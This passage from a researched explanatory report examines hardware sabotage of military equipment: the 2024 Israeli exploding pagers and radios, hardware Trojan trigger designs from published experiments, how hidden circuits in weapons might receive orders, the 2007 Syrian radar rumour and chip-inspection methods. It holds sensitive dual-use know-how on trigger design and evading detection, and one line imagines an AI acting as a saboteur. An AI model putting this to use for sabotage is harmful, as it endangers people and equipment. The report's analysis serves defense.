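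An owner can't remove the function with a software update, because it is part of the silicon. Skorobogatov developed measures that made the attack slower and more expensive, but said that only a new chip design would solve the problem. eeNews Europe reported that Microsemi licensed protection against power analysis for its next generation of FPGAs. This didn't protect chips already soldered into equipment. In 2016, O'Neill was still presenting the ProASIC3 family as suitable for the circuits that arm warheads.

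## What did the exploding pagers of 2024 prove?

On September 17 and 18, 2024, Israel blew up thousands of pagers and two-way radios that its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had secretly sold to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia and political party in Lebanon. The attacks proved that a state can sell rigged equipment to a wary armed group, leave it in place for months or years, and set it off on command. They did not show that hidden hardware can control an enemy's weapons. Mossad built the whole product for a single customer, which would be much harder with a large military's equipment.

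### Who has confirmed what

Israel at first neither confirmed nor denied its role. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed it in November 2024, and Mossad's director, David Barnea, described the operation in a speech in February 2025, according to Eichner's *Mossad head speaks for first time about Hezbollah pager operation*. Two retired agents, masked and using false names, gave more detail in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Much of the other information comes from unnamed officials and people close to Hezbollah, who spoke to Reuters and The Washington Post.

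More claims emerged in September 2026, when Israel's military censor cleared old remarks by Yoav Gallant, the defense minister at the time of the attacks. Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026) reported that the release accompanied a film, *Paging Hezbollah*, which presents Netanyahu as the leader who directed the operation. Bogen's *Mossad secrets or Netanyahu propaganda?* (2026) raised questions about the film's secretive funding and its release around an election. Netanyahu had fired Gallant, and each man has reason to present his own decisions favorably.

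### How Mossad sold the devices

Mossad began getting the radios into Lebanon in 2015, before the pagers, according to a Washington Post investigation that Stars and Stripes (2024) republished. The radios contained hidden explosives, and Israel also used them to listen to Hezbollah's communications for nine years. One of the retired agents told CBS News that Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of them through shell companies, at a price low enough to attract the group but not so low that it caused alarm.

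The radios carried the name of Icom, a Japanese company that had stopped making the model in 2014 and had warned customers about fakes. Icom said afterwards that it was very unlikely to have made the radios. If so, Hezbollah had bought counterfeits of a discontinued product, as American depots sometimes do, but these counterfeits were intended to kill their users.

Fighters would wear the radios in their vests during battle, but Mossad wanted something they carried all the time. The Post's sources dated the pager idea to 2022. Alsumaria's *موت مبكر للسيد حسن نصرالله.. أسرار جديدة عن عملية البيجر* cites a report by the Israeli news site Walla that a woman on Mossad's technology staff had proposed the idea years earlier and that the agency had turned it down, partly because of the cost.

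Mossad needed a bulky pager with room for explosives and a respectable brand name. Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company whose pagers Hezbollah already bought, provided the name without knowing the purpose. Its chairman, Hsu Ching-kuang, said that a former employee and her boss had approached him about three years before the attacks. He let them design their own products and sell them under his brand, according to *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, a Reuters investigation published in The Times of Israel. He was not impressed by their pager, the AR-924, but put it on his company's website.

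Gold Apollo said the pager was "produced and sold by BAC", a consulting company in Budapest, as Fortune (2024) reported. Hsu said the pagers contained a chip his company did not use, according to Michigan Public (2024). But BAC's chief executive said she was only an intermediary, and the Hungarian government said the pagers had never been in Hungary. One of the retired agents later told CBS News that Mossad had set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, and had made the pagers itself.

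The AR-924 and its battery were new, so a careful buyer who searched for them would otherwise have found nothing. Mossad apparently created a sales website, two online battery shops and a promotional video to fill this gap. Someone also praised the battery on a web forum. A former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters, "You want to make sure that if they look, they find something." When other customers asked to buy the pager, Mossad quoted them a high price.

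Hezbollah already trusted the saleswoman. The retired agents and the Post's sources said she did not know about the explosives, though Reuters could not establish this. According to CBS News, she offered the first batch free as an upgrade. Reuters was told that the seller kept cutting the price until Hezbollah's purchasing manager gave in.

Production was slow. Walla reported that Mossad staff assembled the pagers by hand in the gym at the agency's headquarters, in shifts around the clock. The first 500 reached Lebanon a few weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, according to Barnea. Hezbollah began firing on Israel the next day, and Walla reported that Barnea then froze other projects to speed up production. Naharnet's *Israel spy chief says pager bombs 'turned the tables' on Hezbollah* reported that Israeli officials waited to detonate the pagers until more had arrived and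 were in use. By September 2024, Hezbollah had about 5,000.

### Why Hezbollah's checks failed

When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm. Israeli officials believe Hezbollah also took some apart and may have X-rayed them. Mossad had hidden the explosive inside the battery so that these checks would not reveal it.

Users noticed that the pager's battery ran down faster than it should. Battery experts told Reuters that it stored only a fraction of the energy expected for its weight, so a technician with a scale and a discharge tester might have become suspicious. But Hezbollah was still handing out pagers hours before they exploded. L-3 investigated a similar clue when its aircraft display chips began failing more often in the factory.

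Hezbollah also had no golden reference, a unit known to be clean, to check its pagers against. Every AR-924 came from Mossad, so comparing one with another would have shown no difference. NSA, by contrast, had X-rays of the replacement equipment it sent to the US embassy in Moscow.

Checking the seller's credentials would not have helped much either, because the brand license was genuine. American rules that steer contractors toward authorized dealers have the same limitation, since a dealer's authorization does not establish who built the product.

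Better inspection might have stopped the operation. Gallant said that Israel killed someone in Hezbollah after learning in early August 2024 that he suspected the pagers. Israel killed another man at the same time and presented him as the target, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Censorship of Mossad Hezbollah pager mission lifted, new details revealed*. *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot* (Cregor, 2026) reported that Israel passed off his death as misidentification. Testing equipment then arrived in Lebanon, and Israel bombed it along with other targets to disguise the purpose of the attack.

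Netanyahu said Hezbollah had also sent three pagers to Iran for inspection. In the film, he says his security chiefs told him this a week late, according to Ynet's Hebrew review, *המוסד עשה את העבודה, נתניהו קיבל את התהילה*. Gallant told his interviewer that at that point Israel had to act or risk exposure.

The accounts differ in some details. Netanyahu placed the news about Iran in the third week of September, but the Post's sources said he had already met his intelligence advisers about the operation on September 12. The accounts of the killing and the bombing also rest on Israeli claims. However, Gallant and Netanyahu agree on the main points despite their rivalry, and officials had told the Post in 2024 that fear of discovery drove the decision. If these accounts are right, the pagers stayed secret for about a year, and toward the end only because Israel could kill the people who wanted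 to test them.

### How the pagers received the order

A saboteur who hides something in a device usually has to find a way to send it a command. A pager already provides one because it is built to receive radio messages at any time, whereas a steering chip deep inside a missile has no such channel. The pager's owner keeps it charged and within range of the network, an incoming message arouses no suspicion, and one broadcast can reach thousands of pagers at once.

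At about 3:30 p.m. on September 17, pagers across Lebanon and parts of Syria began to beep. The screen showed a notice of an encrypted message in Arabic. The user had to press two buttons to read it, so most people would be holding the pager with both hands. Walla reported that the message appeared to come from Hezbollah's command. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) said the pagers would explode even if nobody pressed the buttons. The Post's sources said this happened less than a minute later, while Walla described explosions continuing for about half an hour.

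The radios exploded the next afternoon, some of them at funerals for people the pagers had killed.

| | Pagers, September 17 | Radios, September 18 |
|---|---|---|
| First deliveries | 2023 | 2015 |
| Number Hezbollah bought | About 5,000 | More than 16,000 |
| Use to Israel before the attack | None | Eavesdropping |
| Killed | At least 12, including two children | At least 30 |
| Wounded | More than 2,750 | More than 750 |

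The casualty figures are early Lebanese counts. Lebanon's government put the total dead at 42, Reuters at 39 and CBS News at about 30. By the Lebanese counts, the radios wounded far fewer people than the pagers but killed more, which fits Gallant's statement that the radios contained several times as much explosive.

It is also unclear how many of the victims were fighters. The Post reported that as many as 3,000 Hezbollah officers and members, most of them in rear-echelon roles, were killed or maimed, along with an unknown number of civilians. A Hezbollah official told Reuters that injuries had taken 1,500 fighters out of action, but Lebanon's foreign minister said most people carrying the pagers were administrators. The retired agents said Mossad had tested the pagers to make sure they would hurt only the person holding them, but Mossad could not know who that would be. United Nations human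 rights experts said the attacks could be war crimes, partly because a treaty that Israel has joined bans booby traps built to look like harmless portable objects. Defenders argued that the harm to civilians was small compared with the military gain.

### Destroying a device is easier than commanding it

Israel could disable the pagers on order, which is the second of the four grades of effect, and the explosives in them also harmed their users. It used the radios to collect leaked information for nine years and then to cause destruction. Neither device let Israel direct anything Hezbollah owned, so Israel could not use either device to aim a rocket or stop one from launching.

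Mossad's payload only had to fit inside the pager, go unnoticed and respond to one signal, and it worked the same way in every pager. A payload meant to take over a missile would have to be far more elaborate and designed for that particular missile. Mossad could not even use the pagers to track their location. One of the agents told CBS News that Hezbollah trusted the pager because it was "a very stupid device by nature".

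The forged message was the closest the attack came to commanding people, since it persuaded them to pick up their pagers and press the buttons. Someone able to send such messages could have sent false orders instead. But that ability would come from access to the paging network, and the orders would work only until a fighter called a colleague to check.

Detonating the pagers also used up Israel's advantage. "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that", the other agent said. Once the pagers had exploded, Hezbollah was bound to examine its radios, so Israel had to detonate those as well.

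According to Gallant, the radios were supposed to be the main attack, but nearly all of them were in warehouses on September 18 and exploded there. He said Israel had considered using the devices on October 11, 2023, as part of a full campaign against Hezbollah, but Netanyahu canceled it. Barnea argued that an attack then would have achieved less, because Hezbollah had only 500 pagers and most of its radios were in storage. Both men may be right about where the radios were, since Hezbollah was apparently saving them for a larger war. Mossad had planted the radios and kept the operation secret, but most of them were in warehouses when the order came.

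### Would the same plan work against a large military?

A plan like Mossad's would face more obstacles in the United States. Hezbollah bought one model from one seller and gave it to thousands of people. The Pentagon has so many suppliers that an outsider who rigged one product would usually reach only a small part of the force. Contractors test major equipment against detailed requirements, and depots open it for repair over many years. An attacker also could not normally bomb an American laboratory to stop a test.

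The operation also took the resources of a state. Mossad had workshops, front companies, intelligence about what Hezbollah wanted to buy, and staff who could work on the project for years. A criminal group, or an AI acting without a government's help, would find these hard to match.

But a large military should not take too much comfort from this. The sabotage of the radios stayed secret for nine years, although storage probably kept most of them away from repair technicians. American acceptance checks also have serious gaps, as BAE's uninspected ice-detector chips showed. And while inspectors know how to look for explosives, a saboteur who wanted only to disable a radio could use a hidden circuit, which would leave no explosive for a scanner or laboratory to find.

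The closest American parallel to the pagers is ordinary equipment that the military buys in bulk under a familiar brand, especially equipment that connects to a network. Aksoy's fake Cisco devices reached military systems this way. An attacker who sold such devices would have many of them in service and a way to send them commands, but would still have to find a path from a network switch to a weapon.

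### What armed forces changed afterwards

The clearest changes were emergency measures in Lebanon and Iran. Hezbollah told members to throw their devices away, and the Lebanese army destroyed suspicious ones in controlled explosions. Lebanon banned pagers and two-way radios from flights out of Beirut. Within days, Iran's Revolutionary Guards suspended the use of all communication devices and began inspecting them. Iran's civil aviation authority later banned passengers from carrying any communication device except mobile phones. Turkish media reported that Turkish intelligence had intercepted another 1,300 rigged pagers on their way to Lebanon, which would mean Mossad had prepared more than it used.

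Hezbollah also began investigating how it had bought the pagers, but an Israeli air strike killed the official in charge, Nabil Kaouk, eleven days after the first explosions.

Larger armed forces have published little about what they changed because of the attacks. The main American rules on counterfeit parts predate the attacks by more than a decade. The NSA published a threat catalog in August 2026, but it covers custom chips, whereas Mossad hid its explosive in a battery.

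A large military would also find the emergency measures hard to copy. A militia can use couriers instead of pagers for a while, but an air force that suspected its radars contained a compromised chip could not throw the radars away. Switching them all off for inspection would achieve much of what the attacker wanted from a kill switch.

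## How would a dormant circuit in a weapon get its order?

A hidden circuit can respond to a condition its designer chose in advance, such as a date, or to a signal that someone sends later. Only a signal lets an outsider choose the moment, and it has to arrive through an input the weapon already accepts. Encryption and isolation block many such signals, but a radar still has to receive echoes and a missile target data. Researchers have built small triggers that work well in the laboratory. The best-known claim that anyone has used such a trigger in war, against Syrian radar in 2007, rests on bloggers' guesses and an anonymous source.

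### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What sets it off | Who chooses the moment | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock or counter | A set amount of running time | The designer, years ahead | Nobody can postpone or cancel it |
| Rare data pattern | One particular value passing through the chip | Anyone who can supply the value | The value must arrive unchanged |
| Sequence of events | Unusual operations in a set order or in quick succession | Anyone who can make the chip perform them | This often means running a program on the chip |
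| Physical condition | Temperature or supply voltage | The weather, or someone with access to the power supply | The timing is imprecise |
| Outside signal | A transmission or message | The attacker | It must get past the weapon's defenses |

An attacker can combine these. An outside signal, for example, usually works by delivering a rare data pattern.

The computer scientists Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan call timed triggers "ticking time bombs," according to Infosec Institute's *Hardware attacks, backdoors and electronic component qualification*. The count starts when the device powers on. Such a trigger suits a server that runs for months better than a missile, which may sit in storage for years and draw power only during tests and one short flight. If the count restarts each time the missile powers on, a long delay will never run out, and a short one may run out during a maintenance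 test. A circuit that could read the date from a navigation receiver would avoid this problem, but only if the date passed through the altered chip.

A dormant circuit could wait for a secret input, which Waksman and Sethumadhavan call a "cheat code." IEEE Spectrum's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008) gave the example of 1,000 extra transistors, hidden among hundreds of millions, that respond to a single 512-bit number. There are about 10<sup>154</sup> such numbers, so the right one will almost certainly never turn up by accident. But the attacker has to get all 512 bits to the chip intact, and filtering or rounding on the way would corrupt them. A shorter code is easier to deliver but more likely to turn up by accident.

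A physical trigger can activate a dormant circuit without a message. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) described earlier research on Trojans that respond to a dip in the supply voltage, which requires access to the device's power supply. They also pointed out that an attacker could design a trigger to work only in the cold, at "the North Pole, but not the tropics." Such a trigger could make weapons fail in an Arctic war, but the attacker could not choose the day, and a cold-weather test might expose it.

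### Two malicious processors

In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues at the University of Illinois showed in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* how much an attacker could do with a small change to a processor. They altered the design of the Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.8 million logic gates, loaded the result onto an FPGA board and ran Linux on it.

Their first version added 959 gates, an increase of 0.05 percent. The processor stopped keeping ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory when a chosen sequence of bytes passed through it. The attacker needed to have a program already running on the computer.

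The second version added 1,341 gates, or 0.08 percent, and did not have this limitation. It could load and run hidden instructions that the computer's own software could not detect. The researchers activated it by sending the computer an unsolicited network packet. The operating system had to examine the packet before discarding it, which passed the data through the processor. The altered circuit found the trigger and loaded a hidden program from the rest of the packet. After that, anyone could log in to any account with the password "letmein." The hidden program then removed itself.

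The attack barely slowed the computer. When King and colleagues used it to steal a file of passwords, other running programs slowed by an average of 1.34 percent. When they stole the same file by logging in with the genuine password, the slowdown was 1.32 percent. Keeping the backdoor permanently active slowed the programs by 13 percent, which an owner might notice.

This experiment has two lessons for weapons. A system that rejects a suspicious message may still set off a Trojan, if the altered chip is the one that examines the message. The attacker also does not have to decide on the effect before the chip leaves the factory, because the instructions can come later. Of the two experiments, this one comes closer to letting an attacker direct a system. But the researchers had the processor's full design, a network connection and a well-documented operating system, and someone trying to subvert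 a missile's steering chip might have none of these.

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan manufactured a processor containing a malicious circuit called A2. The circuit is very small because it counts events with stored electric charge instead of ordinary digital logic. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge builds up, and it leaks away when the wire stops switching. Normal software rarely uses that wire, but a specially written program can switch it repeatedly. After roughly 7 to 14 switches under normal conditions, the charge is high enough to set off the payload, which changes a single bit and gives an ordinary program full control of the processor.

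The trigger can be as small as one gate in a processor of about 100,000 gates. A digital version of the same attack needed 91 gates. The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from -25 to 100 degrees Celsius. None of five ordinary test programs triggered it.

They described the attack as remotely controllable, but the attacker must be able to run a program on the chip. That is realistic for a shared server. For a missile, the people who can load programs are mostly at the manufacturer and the depot, and an attacker who had corrupted those people might not need a Trojan.

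A2 also shows why a trigger might fail in the field. Charge leaks faster from a hot chip, so the wire must switch faster to set off the payload. In a separate test of one version of the trigger, two of the ten chips did not respond at the slowest switching rate. The military version of the ProASIC3 has to work across a wider range of temperatures than the A2 experiment covered. A saboteur can test samples on a bench but usually can't test a trigger inside an enemy's weapon, so they may not know how many weapons would respond.

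### From the antenna to the chip

The shortest route for an order is through a ground radio, whose antenna picks up any transmission on the right frequency, friendly or not. The receiver turns the signal into bits, a decryption unit unscrambles them, and a message check confirms that the sender had the right key. A data bus, the shared wiring that links the electronics, then carries the message to other chips.

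A Trojan in the receiver is the easiest to reach, because it handles incoming bits before they have been checked. A chip beyond the decryption unit is much harder to reach. Without the key, the attacker can't control the decrypted output, so a secret code would come out as gibberish and the message check should discard it. The attacker would also have to steal the key or subvert the decryption unit. A stronger cipher does not help if the altered chip handles the message before decryption, as the Illinois experiment showed with its discarded packet.

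Many military radios also change frequency several times a second in a secret pattern. Anyone who doesn't know the pattern would struggle to get even a short code through.

#### Missiles

A missile in storage is usually switched off, so no signal can wake a circuit inside it. It receives most of its information shortly before launch, when the launcher loads target data through a cable. In flight it may use satellite navigation, radio updates from the launcher, and a seeker, the sensor that finds the target. The attacker therefore has a few minutes to send an order, and has to know that the missile is in the air.

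The steering chip also receives very little of this in its original form. Other chips turn the seeker's signals into an angle and the navigation signals into a position, and discard the rest. A 512-bit code hidden in a radar echo would probably be lost, but the position reaches the steering chip because the missile needs it to steer. A Trojan could therefore use the missile's location as its trigger and make the chip fail whenever the missile entered a certain country. Nobody would have to send the Trojan an order, and encryption would not stop it.

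#### Aircraft

An order could reach a circuit in an aircraft in more ways. Besides radios, data links and navigation equipment, an aircraft has a radar and often a warning receiver, which is designed to pick up enemy radar signals. Ground crews also load routes, maps and lists of known threats before a mission, and connect test equipment between flights.

An order that gets into one of these systems still has to reach the right chip. An F-35 contains several hundred to more than a thousand chips, according to estimates in the *IEEE Spectrum* article. The article suggested that a kill switch might shut off the electronics that launch the fighter's missiles. If that switch were in the launch electronics, a code sent to the radar would have to cross the data bus to reach it. The radar's software would normally pass on only a list of targets, so the attacker might need a second Trojan in the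 radar to forward the code.

#### Ships

A warship stays powered for months at a time, so it is better suited to a timed trigger than a missile is. It also has satellite links, crew computers and connections to other ships, so an order could in principle arrive through an ally's equipment.

Ships sometimes stop transmitting so that an enemy can't locate them. This radio silence prevents a Trojan from sending stolen data or confirming that it has received an order, provided the crew can switch off every transmitter. The Trojan could still receive an order, because the ship's antennas can still pick up signals.

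#### Inputs that stay open

| Input | Usual protection | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Radio messages | Encryption, message checks and frequency changes | Reach a Trojan that handles the signal before the checks |
| Navigation signals | Encryption of military signals | Imitate civilian signals, or use the true date or position as a trigger |
| Radar returns | Varied pulses, which make false echoes easier to spot | Send a pattern that means something only to the Trojan |
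| Maintenance equipment | Guarded depots and signed software | Compromise the equipment and wait for a technician to connect it |
| Mission data | Checks on the files and the people who prepare them | Hide a code in data that looks valid |

Radar is the hardest of these to close because it has to receive unencrypted echoes from enemy aircraft. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, called radar "inherently an open computer door" in a book excerpt, *'Cyber War' by Richard Clarke* (Clarke, 2010). The Washington Times (2013) reported a similar view from Shlomo Narkolayev, an analyst who had worked on cyberwarfare for the Israeli military. He said an attacker could feed false information or malware into a network through its radar.

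Both descriptions make this sound easier than it probably is. A radar's computer treats an echo as a measurement, so an attacker would need a flaw that made the computer run part of the echo as a program. A Trojan avoids that difficulty because it only has to match a pattern. A few unusual pulses could trigger it if it sat early enough in the radar's signal processing.

Maintenance equipment and mission data matter most for weapons that have no radio, because these weapons are isolated only until someone plugs something into them.

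### What each grade of effect needs

An attacker doesn't need a trigger to make chips fail at unpredictable times. Yang and colleagues described a proposed attack in which a corrupt factory alters its manufacturing process so that chips wear out early. The change would affect some chips more than others, and nobody could predict when a particular one would fail.

A dormant circuit needs only one bit of information to disable a weapon on order. It doesn't have to send anything back, and the attacker doesn't need to understand the weapon's software. If the attacker knows the date of the war, a clock can trigger the circuit instead. Mossad's exploding pagers needed only one message, sent over a network that reached all of them at once. A weapon without such a network is harder to disable at a chosen moment, and disabling hundreds together requires either synchronized clocks or a signal that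 all of them can receive.

A circuit that leaks information needs a way to send it out as well as a way to receive its order. In an early experiment that Yang and colleagues cited, researchers added about 100 gates to an encryption chip, which then revealed its key through tiny changes in power draw. The attacker had to be close enough to measure them. The Illinois team designed a Trojan that hid stolen passwords in outgoing network traffic, but tested that one only in simulation. Because a radio already transmits, it is a much better source of leaks than a missile's steering chip. *IEEE Spectrum* gave the example of a backdoor that bypasses a battlefield radio's encryption while the radio appears to work normally.

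To direct a weapon, an attacker has to keep communicating with it to learn where it is and correct its course when something unexpected happens. The attacker also needs to know its software in detail, and a routine update could change the format of its commands and make the circuit's payload useless. The crew of an aircraft or ship would notice that the controls were not working and try to take over.

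A designer could also store several effects in the chip, such as "miss to the left" and "fly straight on," and let a short code select one. This would give the attacker more control than simply disabling the weapon. It would be simpler than directing the weapon because it would need only one-way communication, but the attacker could not pick a new target.

Remotely piloted drones are the most plausible exception. They already have a two-way radio link that carries steering commands to the drone and sends back video and its position. An attacker would still have to defeat the link's encryption, perhaps with a Trojan in the decryption unit, and imitate the control station's commands. A missile that takes no orders after launch has no such link to take over.

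### Did a hidden switch blind Syria's radar?

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The F-15s and F-16s in the raid were not stealthy, yet Syrian forces apparently did not detect them on the way in. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Syrians fired missiles only as the jets were leaving.

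*The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, opens with a theory that had spread through blogs. Bloggers speculated that commercial processors in a Syrian radar contained a backdoor, and that someone had temporarily blocked the radar by sending the processors a code. Adee gave no source for the theory other than the blogs.

Her article also cited an unnamed American defense contractor, who said that a "European chip maker" had recently built a remote kill switch into its processors and that French companies had used the processors in military equipment. The French supposedly wanted to be able to disable the equipment if it fell into hostile hands. Adee could not confirm this, and the contractor did not connect it with Syria.

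Later coverage seems to have combined the two stories. *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons* (Markoff, 2009), in *The New York Times*, said that *IEEE Spectrum* had cited "a European industry source" for the possibility that Israel used a kill switch. It dated that report to the previous December, but Adee's article came out in May 2008 and attributed the idea to bloggers. *Not the First Cyberweapon* (Markoff, September 2010) again dated the report to "last December," which by then would have meant 2009.

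The best evidence for the claim comes from Markoff's own source, an American semiconductor executive who said he had direct knowledge of the operation. The executive told Markoff that Americans had supplied the technology for disabling the radars to Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency. Markoff could not verify this, and he did not report whether the technology was an altered chip, software or a jammer.

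Reports from the months after the raid point to other methods. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target*, from October 2007, said that American industry and retired military officials suspected Israel had used a system like Suter, which attacks air defense networks from the air. It did not establish which methods Israel had combined. *Israel's Cyber Shot at Syria*, a blog post from November 2007 that quoted *Aviation Week* at length, described an attack with electronic weapons and precision bombs on a single radar site near the Turkish border. American intelligence analysts said the whole Syrian radar system went off the air almost immediately afterward. They mentioned jamming and intrusion into computer networks but did not mention a chip.

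Airforce Technology asked how an attack on one site could have silenced radars across Syria. The *Aviation Week* account suggests this could have happened without hidden circuits. Syria's air defenses were centralized and depended on dedicated radio links, so an intruder who entered the network at one point could have affected the rest.

Clarke called the method a matter of conjecture and offered at least three possibilities. In one, a stealthy drone sent data into a radar through the radar's own beam. In another, an Israeli agent had planted a trapdoor in the Russian software that ran the air defenses, which would be a backdoor in code instead of silicon. He also said that the Syrians' screens had shown an empty sky, whereas the American analysts said the radars had gone off the air. A simple kill switch could explain dead radars, but convincingly faking an empty sky would take a much more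 sophisticated payload.

The bombing of the border radar also weakens the chip theory. An air force that could quietly switch off a radar would have less reason to bomb one and alert its operators, although it might have done so in case the switch failed, or because the switch worked only on some models.

No stronger evidence has emerged since. MIT Technology Review's *NSA's Own Hardware Backdoors May Still Be a Problem from Hell* (2013) reported no publicly confirmed cases of anyone deploying a backdoor in computer hardware. In February 2018, *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips*, a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, still described the Syrian story as a rumor. Israel officially took responsibility for the raid the following month. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, covers the competing accounts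 of jamming and network attack but does not list a sabotaged chip among them.

A hidden switch remains possible, since an order could conveniently reach it through the radar's antenna. But the other explanations fit the reported events at least as well and don't require anyone to have altered the chips years earlier. Nobody has ever shown such a chip. Syria and its Russian suppliers had the surviving equipment and a strong motive to find out what had gone wrong, but they also had reasons to keep an embarrassing answer secret, so their silence doesn't settle the question.

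## Can a Trojan be found in a finished chip?

A Trojan can sometimes be found in a finished chip, but the most reliable method destroys the chip. An inspector grinds it down, photographs its circuit with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design. In a 2023 experiment, researchers found 37 of 40 planted changes this way. Methods that leave the chip intact have to set off a trigger the inspector doesn't know, or distinguish a tiny electrical difference from the ordinary variation between chips. Most of these methods also need a clean design or a clean chip for comparison, and the inspector may have neither.

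| Method | What the inspector needs | Does the chip survive? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random functional tests | The correct output for each input | Yes | Any trigger with a long code |
| Directed functional tests | A clean netlist | Yes | Triggers that don't fit the tester's assumptions |
| Side-channel comparison | Usually a few clean chips | Yes | Very small Trojans |
| Electron microscope imaging | A clean layout file and a laboratory | No | Look-alike cells, and chips outside the sample |

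Researchers measure detection rates on Trojans they made themselves, so the rates may not apply to an attacker's Trojans. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice, so little was known about what a real one would look like.

### Setting off the trigger

Chipmakers run functional tests to find manufacturing defects, feeding in inputs and checking the outputs. The software that chooses the inputs is designed to exercise as many of the chip's gates as possible, but it works from the intended design, so it doesn't account for gates an attacker has added. Some chips also test themselves at power-on. Becker and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can alter the self-test too, or design a Trojan that it won't detect, since self-tests usually check for only some of the possible errors.

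Random inputs can set off a short trigger. Suppose a Trojan waits for one particular 32-bit number, and a tester tries a billion random numbers a second. There are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible numbers, so finding the right one takes about 4 seconds on average. A 64-bit trigger has 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion, possibilities, and finding the right one takes about 585 years on average. Trying the numbers in order would halve both times.

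A billion tests a second is already optimistic, because the chip would have to accept a new input on every tick of a one-gigahertz clock. Testing 1,000 chips at once would cut the wait for the 64-bit trigger to about seven months. But each extra bit doubles the wait, so the attacker can cancel that gain by making the trigger ten bits longer. The main limit on the attacker is that a longer trigger takes more gates to recognize and is harder to deliver to a weapon.

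#### Tests that aim at likely triggers

Directed tests are more likely than random ones to set off a Trojan because their designers guess how an attacker would build the trigger. Some wires inside a chip almost always carry a 0 and others almost always a 1. An attacker can connect a trigger to several of these wires so that it fires only when they all carry their rare values at once.

*DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) counts a value as rare if a wire takes it less than 10 percent of the time. If the wires behave independently, four of them will take their rare values together in fewer than one random test in 10,000, and twelve will do so in fewer than one in a trillion.

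The tester doesn't know which wires the attacker chose, and a circuit with 150 rare wires has about 20 million possible groups of four. But a single input that gives 50 of those wires their rare values tests about 230,000 groups at once.

*DETERRENT* searches for such inputs. It first works out which pairs of wires can take their rare values together. A program then learns by trial and error to assemble groups of compatible wires, with larger groups earning higher scores. A logic solver finds an input that gives every wire in a group its rare value. Gohil and colleagues planted 100 Trojans with four-wire triggers in each of several circuits and compared DETERRENT's inputs with random ones. The table gives four of their results.

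| Circuit | Gates | Random tests | Triggers set off | Directed tests | Triggers set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 775 | 5,306 | 10% | 8 | 100% |
| c7552 | 3,513 | 9,357 | 10% | 5,910 | 85% |
| s13207 | 1,801 | 9,659 | 3% | 9,600 | 80% |
| MIPS processor | 23,511 | 25,000 | 0% | 1,304 | 97% |

On another circuit, random tests did almost as well as directed ones. A commercial test generator, built to find defects, set off none of the triggers in the MIPS processor.

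These are large improvements, but they come from simulations of small circuits, and the planted Trojans used the kind of trigger that the software is designed to find. An attacker who knew about the method could avoid rare wires by building a trigger from 64 ordinary ones, each equally likely to carry a 0 or a 1. Such a trigger could be as improbable as any other 64-bit code.

Tests can also miss triggers that depend on a sequence of events. The researchers assumed that the tester could load any value into the circuit's own memory cells, which lets a test skip the steps that would normally produce that value. But the tester's list of cells would not include a counter that the attacker added. The A2 trigger builds up charge as one wire switches repeatedly, so a test that switched the wire once would not set it off.

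Even if a test triggers the Trojan, the tester may not notice. The tester will see the wrong output if the payload disables the chip or changes a result, but every output will still be correct if the payload leaks an encryption key through small changes in power draw.

### Comparing power, timing and emissions

Even a dormant Trojan's gates draw a little current, and connecting them to existing wires slightly slows the signals. An inspector can therefore look for a Trojan by measuring these effects, known as side channels, without triggering it.

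Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed the basic method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). An inspector picks a few chips from a batch, measures their power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions while they run a set of inputs, and then takes the chips apart to confirm that they are clean. The measurements become a fingerprint for the whole family, and the inspector compares every other chip with it statistically, without damaging the chip.

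Trojans are hard to detect from a chip's power use because small variations in manufacturing make even clean chips draw different amounts of power. The inspector has to decide how much difference is suspicious. Suppose clean chips draw 100 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 milliwatts. An inspector who rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the average will reject chips below 94 or above 106 milliwatts. If the variation follows a bell curve, this will wrongly reject about three in every 1,000 clean chips.

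Suppose a Trojan adds 0.05 percent to the circuit, as in the first malicious processor that the University of Illinois team built in 2008. If power draw rises in proportion, the Trojan adds 0.05 milliwatts, or one-fortieth of a standard deviation. Averaging repeated measurements removes the instrument's random noise, but not the differences between chips that hide the Trojan.

Real methods do better than this simple comparison because they use more than one number. They may track moment-to-moment changes in power draw, or measure one region of the chip at a time so that the Trojan makes up a larger share of the signal. *Self-Referencing*, by Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, compares regions of the same chip with each other, since manufacturing variation tends to affect neighboring regions in similar ways. Directed tests help too, because a Trojan draws more current when its trigger fires.

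In 2013, Becker and colleagues estimated that side-channel methods could typically find a Trojan only if it was no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip's design. In a chip with 1.5 million logic cells, that means a Trojan of at least 150 to 1,500 cells. The Trojans in the Illinois processors were near this limit. A2's trigger, which can be a single gate among about 100,000, was well below it. Better instruments may have lowered the limit since then.

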